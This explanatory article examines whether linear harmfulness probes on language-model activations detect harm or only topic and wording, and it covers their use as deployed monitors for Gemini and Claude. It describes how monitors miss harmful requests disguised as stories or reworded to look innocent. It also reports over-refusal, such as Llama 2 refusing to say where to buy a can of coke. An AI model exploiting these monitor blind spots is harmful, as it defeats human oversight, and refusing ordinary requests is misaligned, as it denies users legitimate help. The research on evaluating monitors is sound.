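# Do harmfulness probes read harm or topic? Testing language-model probes on disguised and ordinary prompts

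## What a harmfulness probe is and how it is scored

A harmfulness probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that uses a language model's internal activations to score how harmful a request is. It does not change the model. Researchers fit probes to a few hundred requests labeled harmful or harmless, and the scores then often separate the two classes almost perfectly on plainly worded test requests. But the harmful and harmless requests in these test sets usually also differ in subject and wording, so a probe that responds to any mention of computer intrusion could do about as well as one that responds only to requests for help with an intrusion. Telling these two probes apart requires other test prompts and some knowledge of what a probe computes and what its scores mean.

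### From a prompt to one vector

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each token position, a layer computes an update from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, then adds the update to the position's current vector. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream, and most harmfulness probes take their input from it. The length of the vectors depends on the model. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, worked with 4,096 numbers per position in Llama-3.1-8B and 5,120 in two larger Qwen models. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a 20-token prompt produces 640 such vectors, or about 2.6 million numbers.

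A probe takes a single vector of fixed length, however long the prompt is. The researcher picks one layer and combines the vectors at its token positions into one, which is called pooling. The simplest option is to keep only the last token's vector, the only one computed from the whole prompt. Another is to average over positions, as Tsatsos does over the last 8 tokens. Maximum pooling takes the largest value of each coordinate across positions; *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) does this over the first 64 tokens. The resulting vector may not match any actual token's vector, because each coordinate can come from a different token.

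The choice of pooling affects which direction a probe finds. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted separate probes with last-token and maximum pooling on four small chat models. Both kinds of probe separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, yet their directions lay about 73° apart. A fitted direction therefore depends on how the activations were extracted, and it shouldn't be called the direction in which the model represents harm.

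Pooling also affects what a probe misses. In the Google DeepMind study *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) placed requests for help with cyberattacks inside very long prompts full of ordinary code. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of them, because a short harmful passage hardly changes the average. One that used the highest value of a running average missed under 2%, but it also flagged nearly 14% of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.5% for the plain average.

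### The two standard probes

Write z(x) for the pooled vector of a prompt x. Logistic regression, the first standard probe, learns one weight for each coordinate and an offset b:

s(x) = w · z(x) + b

The dot product w · z(x) multiplies each coordinate by its weight and sums the results. The logistic function, σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), turns the score s into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the prompt is harmful. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss. A harmful training prompt adds −log σ(s) to the loss and a harmless one adds −log(1 − σ(s)), so a confident mistake increases the loss greatly. With thousands of weights and only hundreds of examples, many settings of w fit the training prompts perfectly, so researchers also penalise large weights. Tsatsos also standardises each coordinate beforehand so that none dominates just because its values are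 large.

The second probe needs no optimisation. It takes the mean vector of the harmful training prompts, μ₁, and the mean vector of the harmless ones, μ₀, and uses the direction from one to the other:

v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖, with score s(x) = v · z(x)

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so v has length one. For example, with two coordinates, if μ₁ = (5, 3) and μ₀ = (2, −1), the difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and v = (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt with z(x) = (4, 1) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. The harmful mean scores 5.4 and the harmless mean 0.4, so the new prompt's score is slightly closer to that of the harmful mean.

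Schwarz fits this probe to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests at every layer, then keeps the layer whose scores best rank a second set of 200 requests. In Llorente-Saguer's experiments, the mean-difference probe stopped improving at about 50 examples per class.

Both probes score an activation by its position along a single direction, so changes perpendicular to that direction don't affect the score. Fitting a probe finds a direction along which prompts labeled harmful differ from prompts labeled harmless. Neither formula defines harm, so if every harmful example is about weapons and every harmless one is about cooking, the direction can reflect the difference between weapons and cooking.

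### AUROC, thresholds and why they can disagree

A probe flags every prompt that scores above a chosen threshold. The hit rate is the share of harmful prompts that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged.

Most papers on probes report a figure that avoids the choice of threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, takes its name from a plot of hit rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area has a simpler reading, which Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes as

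AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

where S⁺ is the score of a random harmful prompt and S⁻ that of a random harmless one. It is the probability that the harmful prompt scores higher, with half credit for a tie. Random scoring gives 0.5, and 1 means that every harmful prompt outscores every harmless one.

Suppose four harmful prompts score 9, 7, 6 and 3, and four harmless prompts score 5, 4, 2 and 1. Pairing each harmful prompt with each harmless one gives 16 pairs. The harmful prompts at 9, 7 and 6 score higher than all four harmless ones, which accounts for 12 pairs. The harmful prompt at 3 scores higher than only the 2 and the 1. The harmful prompt therefore scores higher in 14 of the 16 pairs, an AUROC of 0.875. If that last prompt had scored 4, it would have tied with one harmless prompt, and the tie would have counted as half, for a total of 14.5. With a threshold of 4.5, the probe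 flags three of the four harmful prompts and one of the four harmless ones.

Now add 4 to every score, or subtract 5, and leave the threshold alone:

| Scores | Harmful | Harmless | AUROC | Hit rate at 4.5 | False-alarm rate at 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9, 7, 6, 3 | 5, 4, 2, 1 | 0.875 | 75% | 25% |
| All raised by 4 | 13, 11, 10, 7 | 9, 8, 6, 5 | 0.875 | 100% | 100% |
| All lowered by 5 | 4, 2, 1, −2 | 0, −1, −3, −4 | 0.875 | 0% | 0% |

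The order of the prompts doesn't change, so AUROC stays the same. But the decisions become useless, because the probe flags every prompt in one case and none in the other. Something similar can happen when new prompts are longer than the prompts used to set the threshold, or are formatted differently.

Gao reports failures of this kind on a related task. The monitors read an AI agent's activations and predict whether it will carry out an instruction that an attacker has planted in a tool's output. Two monitors with thresholds meant for 10% false alarms had rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on test data. Another had an AUROC of 0.922 over single attempts but, at a threshold meant for 5% false alarms, caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Scoring by case is a stricter test than scoring single attempts, because each case pools ten attempts and the threshold has to exceed most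 of the highest safe scores from these pools. Gao also calls the sample too small, because the plan had required 40 such cases.

Even without any shift, AUROC can hide large differences in performance because it averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag too much harmless traffic to be usable. Llorente-Saguer compared the mean-difference probe with one that he optimised directly for ranking. Across 12 models, their average AUROCs were 0.975 and 0.982, but their hit rates at a 1% false-alarm rate were 71% and 80%. ShieldGemma, a separate safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.939 on the same data but a hit rate of only 30%.

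The threshold also depends on which error rate a researcher chooses to fix. Schwarz sets it at the fifth percentile of the scores for 100 harmful prompts, which aims for a hit rate of about 95% but does not limit the false-alarm rate. A company that must avoid annoying its users would fix the false-alarm rate instead.

### The usual experiment

Researchers usually test a harmfulness probe on plainly harmful requests and everyday harmless ones. The harmful requests often come from AdvBench, a list of 520 direct instructions to help with something harmful, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 for a study of attacks on chat models. The harmless requests often come from Alpaca, a collection of general-purpose instructions from Stanford University; a typical one is a request for three tips for staying healthy. The researchers fit the probe to some of these prompts and measure its AUROC on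 a random held-out portion.

Llorente-Saguer's version is careful and typical. He fitted the direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chose the layer using another 50 of each, and tested the probe on the remaining 370 AdvBench prompts and 500 Alpaca prompts. The ranking-optimised probe averaged an AUROC of 0.992 over 12 models of roughly 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The test prompts form 185,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, and on average the probe ranked about 1,500 of these pairs in the wrong order.

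Testing on the held-out portion shows that the probe has not merely memorised its training examples. It cannot show much more, because the held-out prompts come from the same two collections and differ in subject and phrasing in the same ways as the training prompts. These differences include the full stop at the end of AdvBench prompts, which Llorente-Saguer had to remove.

### Probes as monitors of deployed models

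Companies now use probes to screen live traffic, so it matters in practice whether a probe responds to harm or to topic. They do this mainly because probes cost so little. The usual alternative is to have a second language model read every request, which can double the computing bill if the two models are similar in size. A probe reuses activations that the first model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor, and their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

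Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a similar arrangement for Claude, in which a linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Anthropic reports that the system adds about 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of deployment. The design can tolerate some false alarms from the probe, since each leads to a second check instead of a refusal. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was also deploying probes against cyber misuse. In Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), the company warned that blocking suspicious traffic in real time would hinder legitimate research and some defensive work.

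Cybersecurity is a hard case because, as Kramár and colleagues point out, harmful cyber requests closely resemble valuable defensive ones and bear some resemblance to ordinary coding requests, which are far more common. They therefore measured false alarms separately on ordinary coding prompts and on innocent security questions, such as a request to explain how a past breach worked. They also rewrote attack requests as parts of a story to see whether the classifiers still caught them. The table compares the plain averaging probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a monitor and with the probe they selected, which scores short windows of tokens and keeps the highest score.

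| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary coding | False alarms, innocent security requests | Missed, plain attack requests | Missed, attacks rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 1.05% | 11.41% | 13.69% | 47.56% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.71% | 8.58% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.09% | 8.58% | 20.65% |

When attacks are rare, even a false-alarm rate of 0.7% can make most flags false. If one request in a thousand is an attack, then in a million requests the selected probe would catch about 914 of the 1,000 attacks and flag about 7,000 harmless requests, so almost nine flags in ten would be false. This explains why Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on innocent security requests 2. They also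 found that a combined system, in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a lower error than the probe or Gemini alone, though with wide error bars.

The selected probe flagged innocent security requests nearly ten times as often as ordinary coding prompts. Part of that gap reflects the low weight given to these false positives, and the language model shows an even larger gap. A classifier that responds partly to the subject of security would also be expected to produce such a gap, and it would harm defenders by flagging their legitimate requests.

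## Harm, topic, wording and refusal

A question about a past security breach and a request for help with an attack have the same subject and often use the same words, but they may differ in length, phrasing, source dataset and how likely the model is to refuse them. A probe's score could depend on any of these properties. Most of them vary together in ordinary prompts, so researchers have to define each one before they can hold some fixed and vary another.

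### What a score could follow

Whether a request is harmful depends on what it asks the model to do. Under the labeling rule that Schwarz uses, a request is harmful if fulfilling it would materially enable, facilitate or carry out harm. Dangerous vocabulary alone does not make a request harmful, and neither does harmful material that the user wants the model to analyse, translate, moderate or inspect for defence. For example, a moderator who pastes in a threatening message and asks whether it breaks a forum's rules is making a harmless request.

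Topic is the subject matter of a request, whatever the request asks about it. "How do banks detect forged cheques?" and "How do I forge a cheque?" are both about cheque forgery. The definition leaves out the requested action because, if detecting forgery and committing it counted as two topics, topic and harm would coincide and no test could separate them.

Wording means the words in the prompt. Words such as "kill", "bomb" and "steal" are common in harmful requests, and a probe's score could rise whenever one appears. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 harmless questions that are worded like harmful ones. Some use a word in an innocent sense ("to execute a plan"), some apply a violent verb to a harmless target, such as garden weeds, and some set the violence in a video game. An early version of Meta's Llama 2 refused to say where to buy a can of coke, on the grounds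 that the question was about illegal drugs. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to lexical overfitting, an excessive sensitivity to certain words.

A probe can make the same mistake. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes how a probe trained to predict a word's grammatical category may mostly detect the word itself, and get the category right only because the two are correlated. A harmfulness probe could likewise detect the word "malware" and get the label right only because that word is correlated with harm.

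Form covers the rest of how a request is written: whether it is a question or a command, and its length, register, spelling and punctuation. AdvBench prompts are commands, while every XSTest prompt is a one-sentence question. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tests monitors on harmful requests rewritten as questions or in slang, technical terms, dialect or misspelled English. Other prompts in the set add an argument that makes the request seem legitimate. None of these changes affects what the user wants done, so the label stays the same.

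The source of a prompt is the dataset it came from. The people and programs that write prompts leave regularities in them, such as whether a prompt ends with a full stop. When the harmful prompts all come from AdvBench and the harmless ones all come from Alpaca, source matches the label exactly. Schwarz acknowledges that even carefully matched pairs may carry traces of the language model that drafted them or the reviewer who selected them.

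The inclination to refuse differs from all of these because it belongs to the model. Two models can differ in how likely they are to refuse the same request, whose harm is the same in both cases. Mishra and colleagues write the score of a monitor built on a given model as

s(x) = a · J(x) + b · P(x) + ε

J(x) is the model's judgment of the request, P(x) rises with the probability that the model will refuse it, a and b are weights, and ε is the remainder. Nobody can recover a and b from the score alone, because J(x) and P(x) both depend on the same request. J(x) also combines several features, including the topic and the requested act, so the score could still track topic even if an experiment showed that b was zero. Experiments that separate harm from refusal therefore do not necessarily separate harm from topic.

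### Why the text does not settle the label

Schwarz expresses the label as a relation:

H = h(T, I, C)

The label H, harmful or harmless, depends jointly on the text of the request (T), the intent behind it (I) and the context of use (C), which includes the user's authorization and role and the target of the action. This relation is conceptual and does not specify how the three inputs combine. Topic describes T and cannot establish whether the user has permission.

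A user may state some of the context in the request, such as "I administer this server", but annotators have only the text and cannot check whether the statement is true. They therefore apply Schwarz's rule to the request as expressed, and count authorization only if the user states it. If they cannot determine the action, target, authorization or likely effect, they label the request "uncertain".

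This makes labeling workable, but it replaces H with a label that depends only on T. A probe could match every such label and still be wrong about a user who lies about having permission.

The table applies the definitions to some difficult cases. The Python and malware examples come from Röttger and colleagues and from Schwarz, and the other two are illustrations.

| Request | Topic | Alarming words | Label | What decides the label |
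|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill a Python process | Programming | Yes | Harmless | The target |
| Kill a person | Violence | Yes | Harmful | The target |
| Analyse a malicious program during an authorized incident response | Malware | Yes | Harmless | The action and the stated authorization |
| Adapt the program for unauthorized deployment | Malware | Yes | Harmful | The action and the stated lack of authorization |
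| Write 50 messages from a grandson who urgently needs money, with a blank for the grandmother's name | Family and money | No | Harmful | The evident use |
| List the open ports on a company's network | Network security | Few | Depends on the sender | Authorization outside the text |

The two "kill" requests share a verb, so a probe that responds only to the verb would score them alike. But one request is about programming and the other is about violence, so a probe that follows topic and ignores the requested action would still rank them correctly. The pair can therefore show that a score depends on more than an alarming word, but not whether it follows harm or topic.

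The malware pair is harder because the topic and much of the technical vocabulary stay the same. A probe that relies on either would give both requests similar scores. Lowering the threshold to block the request from the person deploying the malware would then also block the request from the analyst trying to contain it.

The request for 50 messages is harmful, but no single word in it is alarming. One such message could come from a real grandson in trouble. Asking for 50 copies with a blank for the name makes it a template for fraud. A classifier has to combine several parts of the request to find this evidence. A prompt can also contain no evidence of a harmful aim. Someone planning a robbery may ask when a jeweller's shop closes, in the same words a customer would use. Under the rule for expressed requests, this prompt is harmless whoever sends it.

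### One text, two senders

The last request in the table shows a limit of every classifier that works from text. Suppose a security tester hired by the company and an intruder both send it, word for word, with the same earlier conversation and system instructions. The model computes the same activations for both, apart from negligible rounding differences, so any probe gives them the same score and any threshold flags both or neither. In an AUROC calculation, the two prompts tie and get half credit, the same as guessing.

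If a share p of the people who send a given text have a harmful purpose or lack authorization, the lowest error rate a classifier can reach on that text is the smaller of p and 1 − p. For example, if 90 of 100 senders are authorized and 10 are not, allowing every request makes 10 mistakes and blocking every request makes 90. The average of this minimum over all the texts that users send is the lowest error any classifier of the text can reach, even with a larger probe or more training data.

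More information can settle the label when a request's text doesn't. Schwarz suggests that decisions could also draw on authenticated evidence of the user's role and authorization and of who owns the target system, with rate limits and human review as further safeguards. Missing information doesn't excuse errors on requests whose text does settle the label, such as the malware pair, which states both the action and the authorization.

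### Three meanings of "the probe reads harm"

"A probe reads harm" can mean that the probe's score depends on harm, that harm can be decoded from the model's activations, or that the model uses information about harm. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

A probe's score depends on harm if it rises when the requested action becomes harmful while topic, wording and form stay the same. Researchers test this by applying the fitted probe, unchanged, to harmful and harmless prompts that are matched in these respects. The result applies to that one probe, with its particular layer, pooling and training data.

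Harm is decodable from a model's activations if some probe, given suitable training examples, can separate harmful from harmless requests even when their other properties match. A particular probe may still fail to do so. Schwarz found that probes trained on ordinary prompts ranked same-topic pairs much less accurately than ordinary pairs, while probes trained on same-topic pairs did well.

A model uses a piece of information if changing it inside the model changes what the model does. Showing this requires intervening on the activations, because a probe only measures them.

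*Safety Beyond the Interface* shows how easily these claims can be confused. This 2026 study trained small classifiers on the final-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They reached F1 scores of 83% to 99% on three benchmarks (F1 combines the hit rate with the share of flags that are correct). The study concludes that "safety-relevant information already lives in LLM hidden states" and describes the method as reusing the model's own safety signals. The scores show that the classifiers can separate the labels in these benchmarks, but not that they do so by detecting harm rather than topic, or that the model uses the same information as a safety signal.

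Research on probes has long raised the concern that a probe can decode information the model doesn't use. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments that repeatedly trained linear probes for properties such as parts of speech and removed the directions they found. Even when the probes performed well, removing these directions did not always reduce the model's own task performance much. One possible reason, given in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

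*Compositional Unalignment* (2026) reports a related result in a model that takes images as well as text. Researchers recovered directions associated with harmful inputs from the model's activations, but the model still gave safe responses after they removed those directions. This is evidence against the simplest account, in which the model's safe behaviour depends on them. The model could still hold the same information elsewhere, in a form that the removal did not affect.

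A weak probe result also doesn't prove that a model ignores the information being probed. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the activations at the objects' positions, yet replacing those activations changed the answer. In the final layer, probes could decode the count from the activations at these positions, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

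In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared what a probe responds to with what affects a language model's output. Their probe distinguishes true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into a large set of simpler features, and ranked the features by how closely each aligns with the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer is to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though that is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance.

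Tiwari and colleagues then removed sets of features and counted how many of the model's answers changed. When they built the rankings from half of the statements and tested on the other half, removing the shared features changed 12.2% of answers. Removing the same number of probe-only features changed 8.5%, and removing random ones changed 1.0%. The gap between the first two figures is modest, and the experiment tested truth, not harm, in only one model. It still shows that a probe's weights are a poor guide to which features the model uses.

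The best-known evidence that models use information about harm comes from Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They subtracted the mean activation of harmless instructions from that of harmful ones, both taken at the last token of the instruction, and added the resulting vector to the activations of harmless instructions. When asked whether these prompts could cause harm, the model normally answered "No", but with the vector added it began to answer "Certainly". A stronger tendency to refuse would not easily explain this change, because "Certainly" expresses agreement. Adding a separate refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

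This intervention shows that the model uses something in the vector, which no probe score could show, but it doesn't establish whether that is harm or topic. The harmful instructions came from collections such as AdvBench and the harmless ones largely from Alpaca, so the difference between their means can include topic and wording as well as harm. Adding the vector might make a harmless request resemble one about weapons, and the model could then reasonably answer that the prompt might cause harm. Distinguishing harm from topic still depends on how researchers matched the prompts.

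Models may also differ in which internal representations they use when refusing. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found through causal tests that OLMo-3's refusals depended on a narrow harm signal and not on the model's broader moral representations. Llama's refusals, however, appeared to draw on broader moral content.

### Is topic legitimate evidence of harm?

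One objection to this kind of testing is that a good monitor should take topic into account. Requests about malware are more often harmful than requests about soup, and a classifier that ignored this would lose information. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues more generally that such correlations are inevitable in large training sets and partly desirable, because a model can fall back on them when a text is ambiguous. For example, it is sensible to assume by default that a person is happy to receive a gift, although this is sometimes false.

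Probability theory supports the objection up to a point. For a request x on topic t, Bayes' rule gives

odds(harmful | x, t) = odds(harmful | t) × P(x | harmful, t) / P(x | harmless, t)

The first factor is the base rate for the topic, expressed as odds. The second is the request's frequency among harmful requests on that topic divided by its frequency among harmless ones. Suppose 2% of malware requests are harmful, which is odds of 1 to 49, and one request is 49 times as common among the harmful ones as among the harmless ones. The probability that it is harmful is then 50%. If only one soup request in 10,000 is harmful, a soup request with the same ratio of 49 has about a 0.5% probability of being harmful, so a monitor would be right to treat the two requests differently.

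But the first factor is the same for every malware request, so a monitor needs the second factor to distinguish the analyst from the person deploying the program. A probe that responded only to topic would assign every malware request a 2% chance of harm, which would be correct on average but almost useless for deciding whom to refuse. Among 10,000 malware requests, any threshold would either miss all 200 harmful ones or block all 9,800 legitimate ones. Flagging them all would do less damage in a first filter such as Anthropic's, where a flag leads only to a second check.

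The base rate also has to come from the traffic the monitor will handle. In a training set made of AdvBench and Alpaca, nearly every request about hacking is harmful because of how researchers combined the two collections. At a security company, most such requests may be routine work. A probe that learned the base rate from that training set would give topic far too much weight at the company.

Researchers can train a probe on natural traffic, leaving in the correlations between topic and harm, and then test whether it separates harmful from harmless requests on the same topic. A probe can pass this test if it uses topic as a default but gives more weight to the requested action when the text makes that action clear. A probe that relies on topic alone will do no better than chance.

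## Why a near-perfect score on ordinary prompts proves little

A probe that responds only to topic can't tell a malware analyst from someone deploying the malware, but it can still score close to 1 on ordinary prompts. This follows from two premises:

1. Ordinary harmful and harmless prompts differ in topic, wording, form and source as well as in harm.
2. A probe that closely follows any one of these differences, including harm, can score near 1.

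A score near 1 therefore doesn't show which difference the probe follows.

The full stops in AdvBench are an extreme example. Every AdvBench prompt ends in a punctuation mark, compared with 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts that Llorente-Saguer used. He found that checking only for this mark gave an AUROC above 0.99, although the mark has nothing to do with what the user wants. Stripping the punctuation removed this difference but left the others, which are widespread enough that even random directions detected some of them. On his full test set, a randomly chosen direction had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.74, depending on the model, after he reversed any direction that scored below 0.5.

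### A model with two cues

A small calculation shows how different probes can perform equally well on one test but not on another. Suppose T is 1 if a prompt is on a topic typical of harmful requests, such as weapons, and 0 otherwise. H is 1 if the prompt is harmful and 0 otherwise. A probe's score is a weighted sum of T and H plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

Call the difference between the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts the gap. When we compare one random harmful prompt with one random harmless prompt, their score difference averages the gap and has a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of the two noise terms add. The harmful prompt scores higher with probability

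AUROC = Φ(gap / √2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

Suppose a topic reader has score 4T, a harm reader has score 4H, and a mixed reader has score 3.5T + H. On ordinary prompts, T and H are both 1 for harmful prompts and both 0 for harmless ones, so the mixed reader's gap is 4.5. If every prompt is on the same topic, only H differs, and the mixed reader's gap is 1. If the harmful prompts have innocent topics and the harmless ones have alarming topics, the mixed reader's average score is 1 on harmful prompts and 3.5 on harmless ones, a gap of −2.5.

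| Probe | Ordinary prompts | Topic matched | Topic and harm opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic reader, 4T | 0.998 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| Harm reader, 4H | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Mixed reader, 3.5T + H | 0.999 | 0.76 | 0.04 |

On ordinary prompts, the three probes score almost the same, with the mixed reader slightly ahead because it uses both cues. A researcher who picked the highest-scoring probe would get one that gives harm less than a quarter of the total weight.

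Hit rates at a low false-alarm rate also don't show whether a probe reads harm or topic. With a threshold that allows 1% false alarms, the topic reader and the harm reader each catch 95.3% of ordinary harmful prompts, and the mixed reader catches 98.5%. These figures are still useful for judging how well a probe would work on similar traffic.

The low AUROCs in the table's last column are informative because they are far from chance. An AUROC of 0.5 is ambiguous, since both the topic reader and a probe that outputs random numbers get it on matched topics. An AUROC of 0.04 is very unlikely to come from random numbers. With 100 prompts in each class, random scoring has a standard error of about 0.04, so it would nearly always land between 0.4 and 0.6. Reversing the sign of the mixed reader's scores would raise its AUROC to 0.96, so the probe separates the two classes well on these prompts but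 ranks them in the wrong order.

If a probe detects harm but its signal weakens, its score falls towards 0.5 but not below it. A score far below 0.5 means that the probe is tracking something negatively correlated with harm in the test set, which could be topic, wording or the model's tendency to refuse.

The common practice of reporting the "effective AUROC", the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, would hide this result. Llorente-Saguer reports it because some of his methods don't fix in advance which end of the scale means harm. On an adversarial split, it would turn 0.04 into 0.96, making a probe that nearly always scores harmful prompts below harmless ones look excellent.

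### Saturation is not evidence of topic reading

It is sometimes tempting to go further and treat a near-perfect score as a sign that the probe reads topic. Bayes' rule shows why this is too strong:

odds(topic reader | score near 1) = odds(topic reader) × P(score near 1 | topic reader) / P(score near 1 | harm reader)

The odds compare a probe that detects topic with one that detects harm. Either would very probably score near 1 on ordinary prompts, so the last ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change. A careful human annotator would also score near 1, and that score would not show that the annotator was judging prompts by their topic.

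A near-perfect score is still useful because it shows that the code works and that the chosen layer and pooling method preserve some information that separates the two classes. If a probe scored 0.6 on ordinary prompts, there would be little reason to test it on harder ones.

A text-only baseline, trained on the same labels but given only the words, can provide further evidence. If it also scores near-perfectly, the test can be passed without activations, so the probe's score can't show that the activations contributed anything beyond the wording. Mishra and colleagues found this on new prompts from the sources they had trained on. All their activation monitors had AUROCs of at least 0.998, while classifiers trained on sentence embeddings (vectors that summarise a text's meaning) had 0.98 to 0.99 and even a word-count classifier had 0.96 to 0.98. This shows that a shortcut exists but not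 that the probe uses it, because two classifiers can reach the same score using different information.

A drop in score on an adversarial split is more direct evidence, because the researcher tests the probe itself, with its fitted weights unchanged, on prompts where harm no longer coincides with topic and wording. But the drop could have several causes other than topic reading.

The harm may be less evident in disguised prompts, either because the text expresses it faintly or because a small model fails to detect it. In the two-cue model, a pure harm reader that receives only a quarter of the usual signal has a gap of 1 and an AUROC of 0.76. The mixed reader has the same AUROC on matched topics, so AUROC alone can't distinguish the two readers.

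Unusual length or formatting may add noise to the activations. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise lowers the harm reader's score from 0.998 to 0.92. Labeling errors can also lower the score, and prompts near the boundary are harder to label. If 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, even a probe that ranks every truly harmful prompt above every truly harmless one scores only 0.90.

The probe may also measure the model's inclination to refuse, which a good disguise lowers. If the researcher reports hit rates at a fixed threshold instead of AUROC, the fall may reflect a uniform shift in scores that leaves their ranking unchanged.

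Weak signals, noise and a modest share of wrong labels can pull the score of a probe that reads harm towards 0.5, but they can't lower it much further. Refusal can push the score far below 0.5, because models may refuse innocent prompts that sound alarming more often than disguised harmful ones.

### How ties decide which probe gets used

Saturation also affects how researchers build probes. They usually choose the layer and the strength of the penalty on large weights by cross-validation, in which they fit each candidate to part of the training data, measure its AUROC on the rest, and rotate the parts. When every candidate scores near 1, the scores no longer distinguish them, and the choice depends on how the software breaks ties.

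In an appendix by Mishra and colleagues, for instance, every penalty they tried gave a cross-validated AUROC of about 1 with 100 training examples per class. A program that breaks ties by keeping the first option would have chosen the strongest penalty only because it came first in their list.

A very strong penalty turns logistic regression into the mean-difference probe. The penalty keeps the weights near zero, where the logistic function gives every prompt a probability of about one half. Each harmful example then pulls the weights towards its own activation vector, and each harmless example pushes them away from its own equally strongly. With equal numbers in each class, the total pull is along μ₁ − μ₀, the difference between the class means. Mishra and colleagues confirmed this in their data, where the cosine between the two probes' directions was at least 0.999 (a cosine of 1 means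 identical directions).

For their main results, they used another rule, which treated AUROCs within 0.001 of each other as tied and broke ties by lowest cross-entropy loss, then weakest penalty, then middle layer. They ran the first-maximum rule as a check and compared the two probes on harmful requests reworded to look innocent and harmless requests reworded to look alarming. They allowed each probe as many false alarms as the model's own refusals produce.

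| Position of the vector | Rule for ties | Harmful reworded prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Last token before the reply | Main rule | 40.3% |
| Last token before the reply | First maximum | 47.9% |
| Last token of the instruction | Main rule | 26.1% |
| Last token of the instruction | First maximum | 24.8% |

These are medians over 15 models. At the last token before the reply, the tie-breaking rule changed the hit rate by more than seven percentage points. The first-maximum probe's scores also tracked each model's own refusals much more closely. The cross-validated AUROC did not reveal either difference.

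Breaking ties by cross-entropy loss is better than breaking them by list order, but the loss is still computed on ordinary prompts. Confident correct answers lower the loss whatever cue they come from, so in the two-cue model this method would again tend to favour the mixed reader. A researcher who wants a harm reader needs validation prompts on which topic readers and harm readers score differently, and must keep them separate from the final test set.

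Near-perfect scores also give little basis for choosing which layer to probe. In three of the four model families that Llorente-Saguer tested, the AUROC of his projection-based probes exceeded 0.92 from the early layers onward and stayed near the maximum. His validation procedure chose layer 10 of 24 for the base version of Qwen3.5 and layer 22 for its chat version. He notes that the choice hardly affects the headline scores when the curves are this flat. It could still affect scores on prompts where topic and harmfulness don't match, since early layers have done less of the processing that combines words into a requested action.

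### Testing on unseen datasets

A natural response is to test probes on datasets left out of training. Fomin (2026) did this in *When Benchmarks Lie* with 18 datasets and about 105,000 prompts. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, instructions planted in emails or tool outputs, and attempts to extract hidden information. The harmless prompts ranged from everyday questions to emails from the company Enron.

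Fomin merged two closely related datasets, which left 17. He trained a linear probe on 16 of them, tested it on the other, and repeated this until every dataset had been left out once. He then compared the results with those from ordinary cross-validation, in which prompts from every dataset appear in both the training and test data.

| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
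| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The cross-validation scores lie within 0.003 of each other, while the scores on unseen datasets range from 0.83 to 0.92. Cross-validation is also a poor guide to which model will do well on unseen datasets. Llama-3.1-8B has the lowest cross-validation score but the second-highest score on those datasets.

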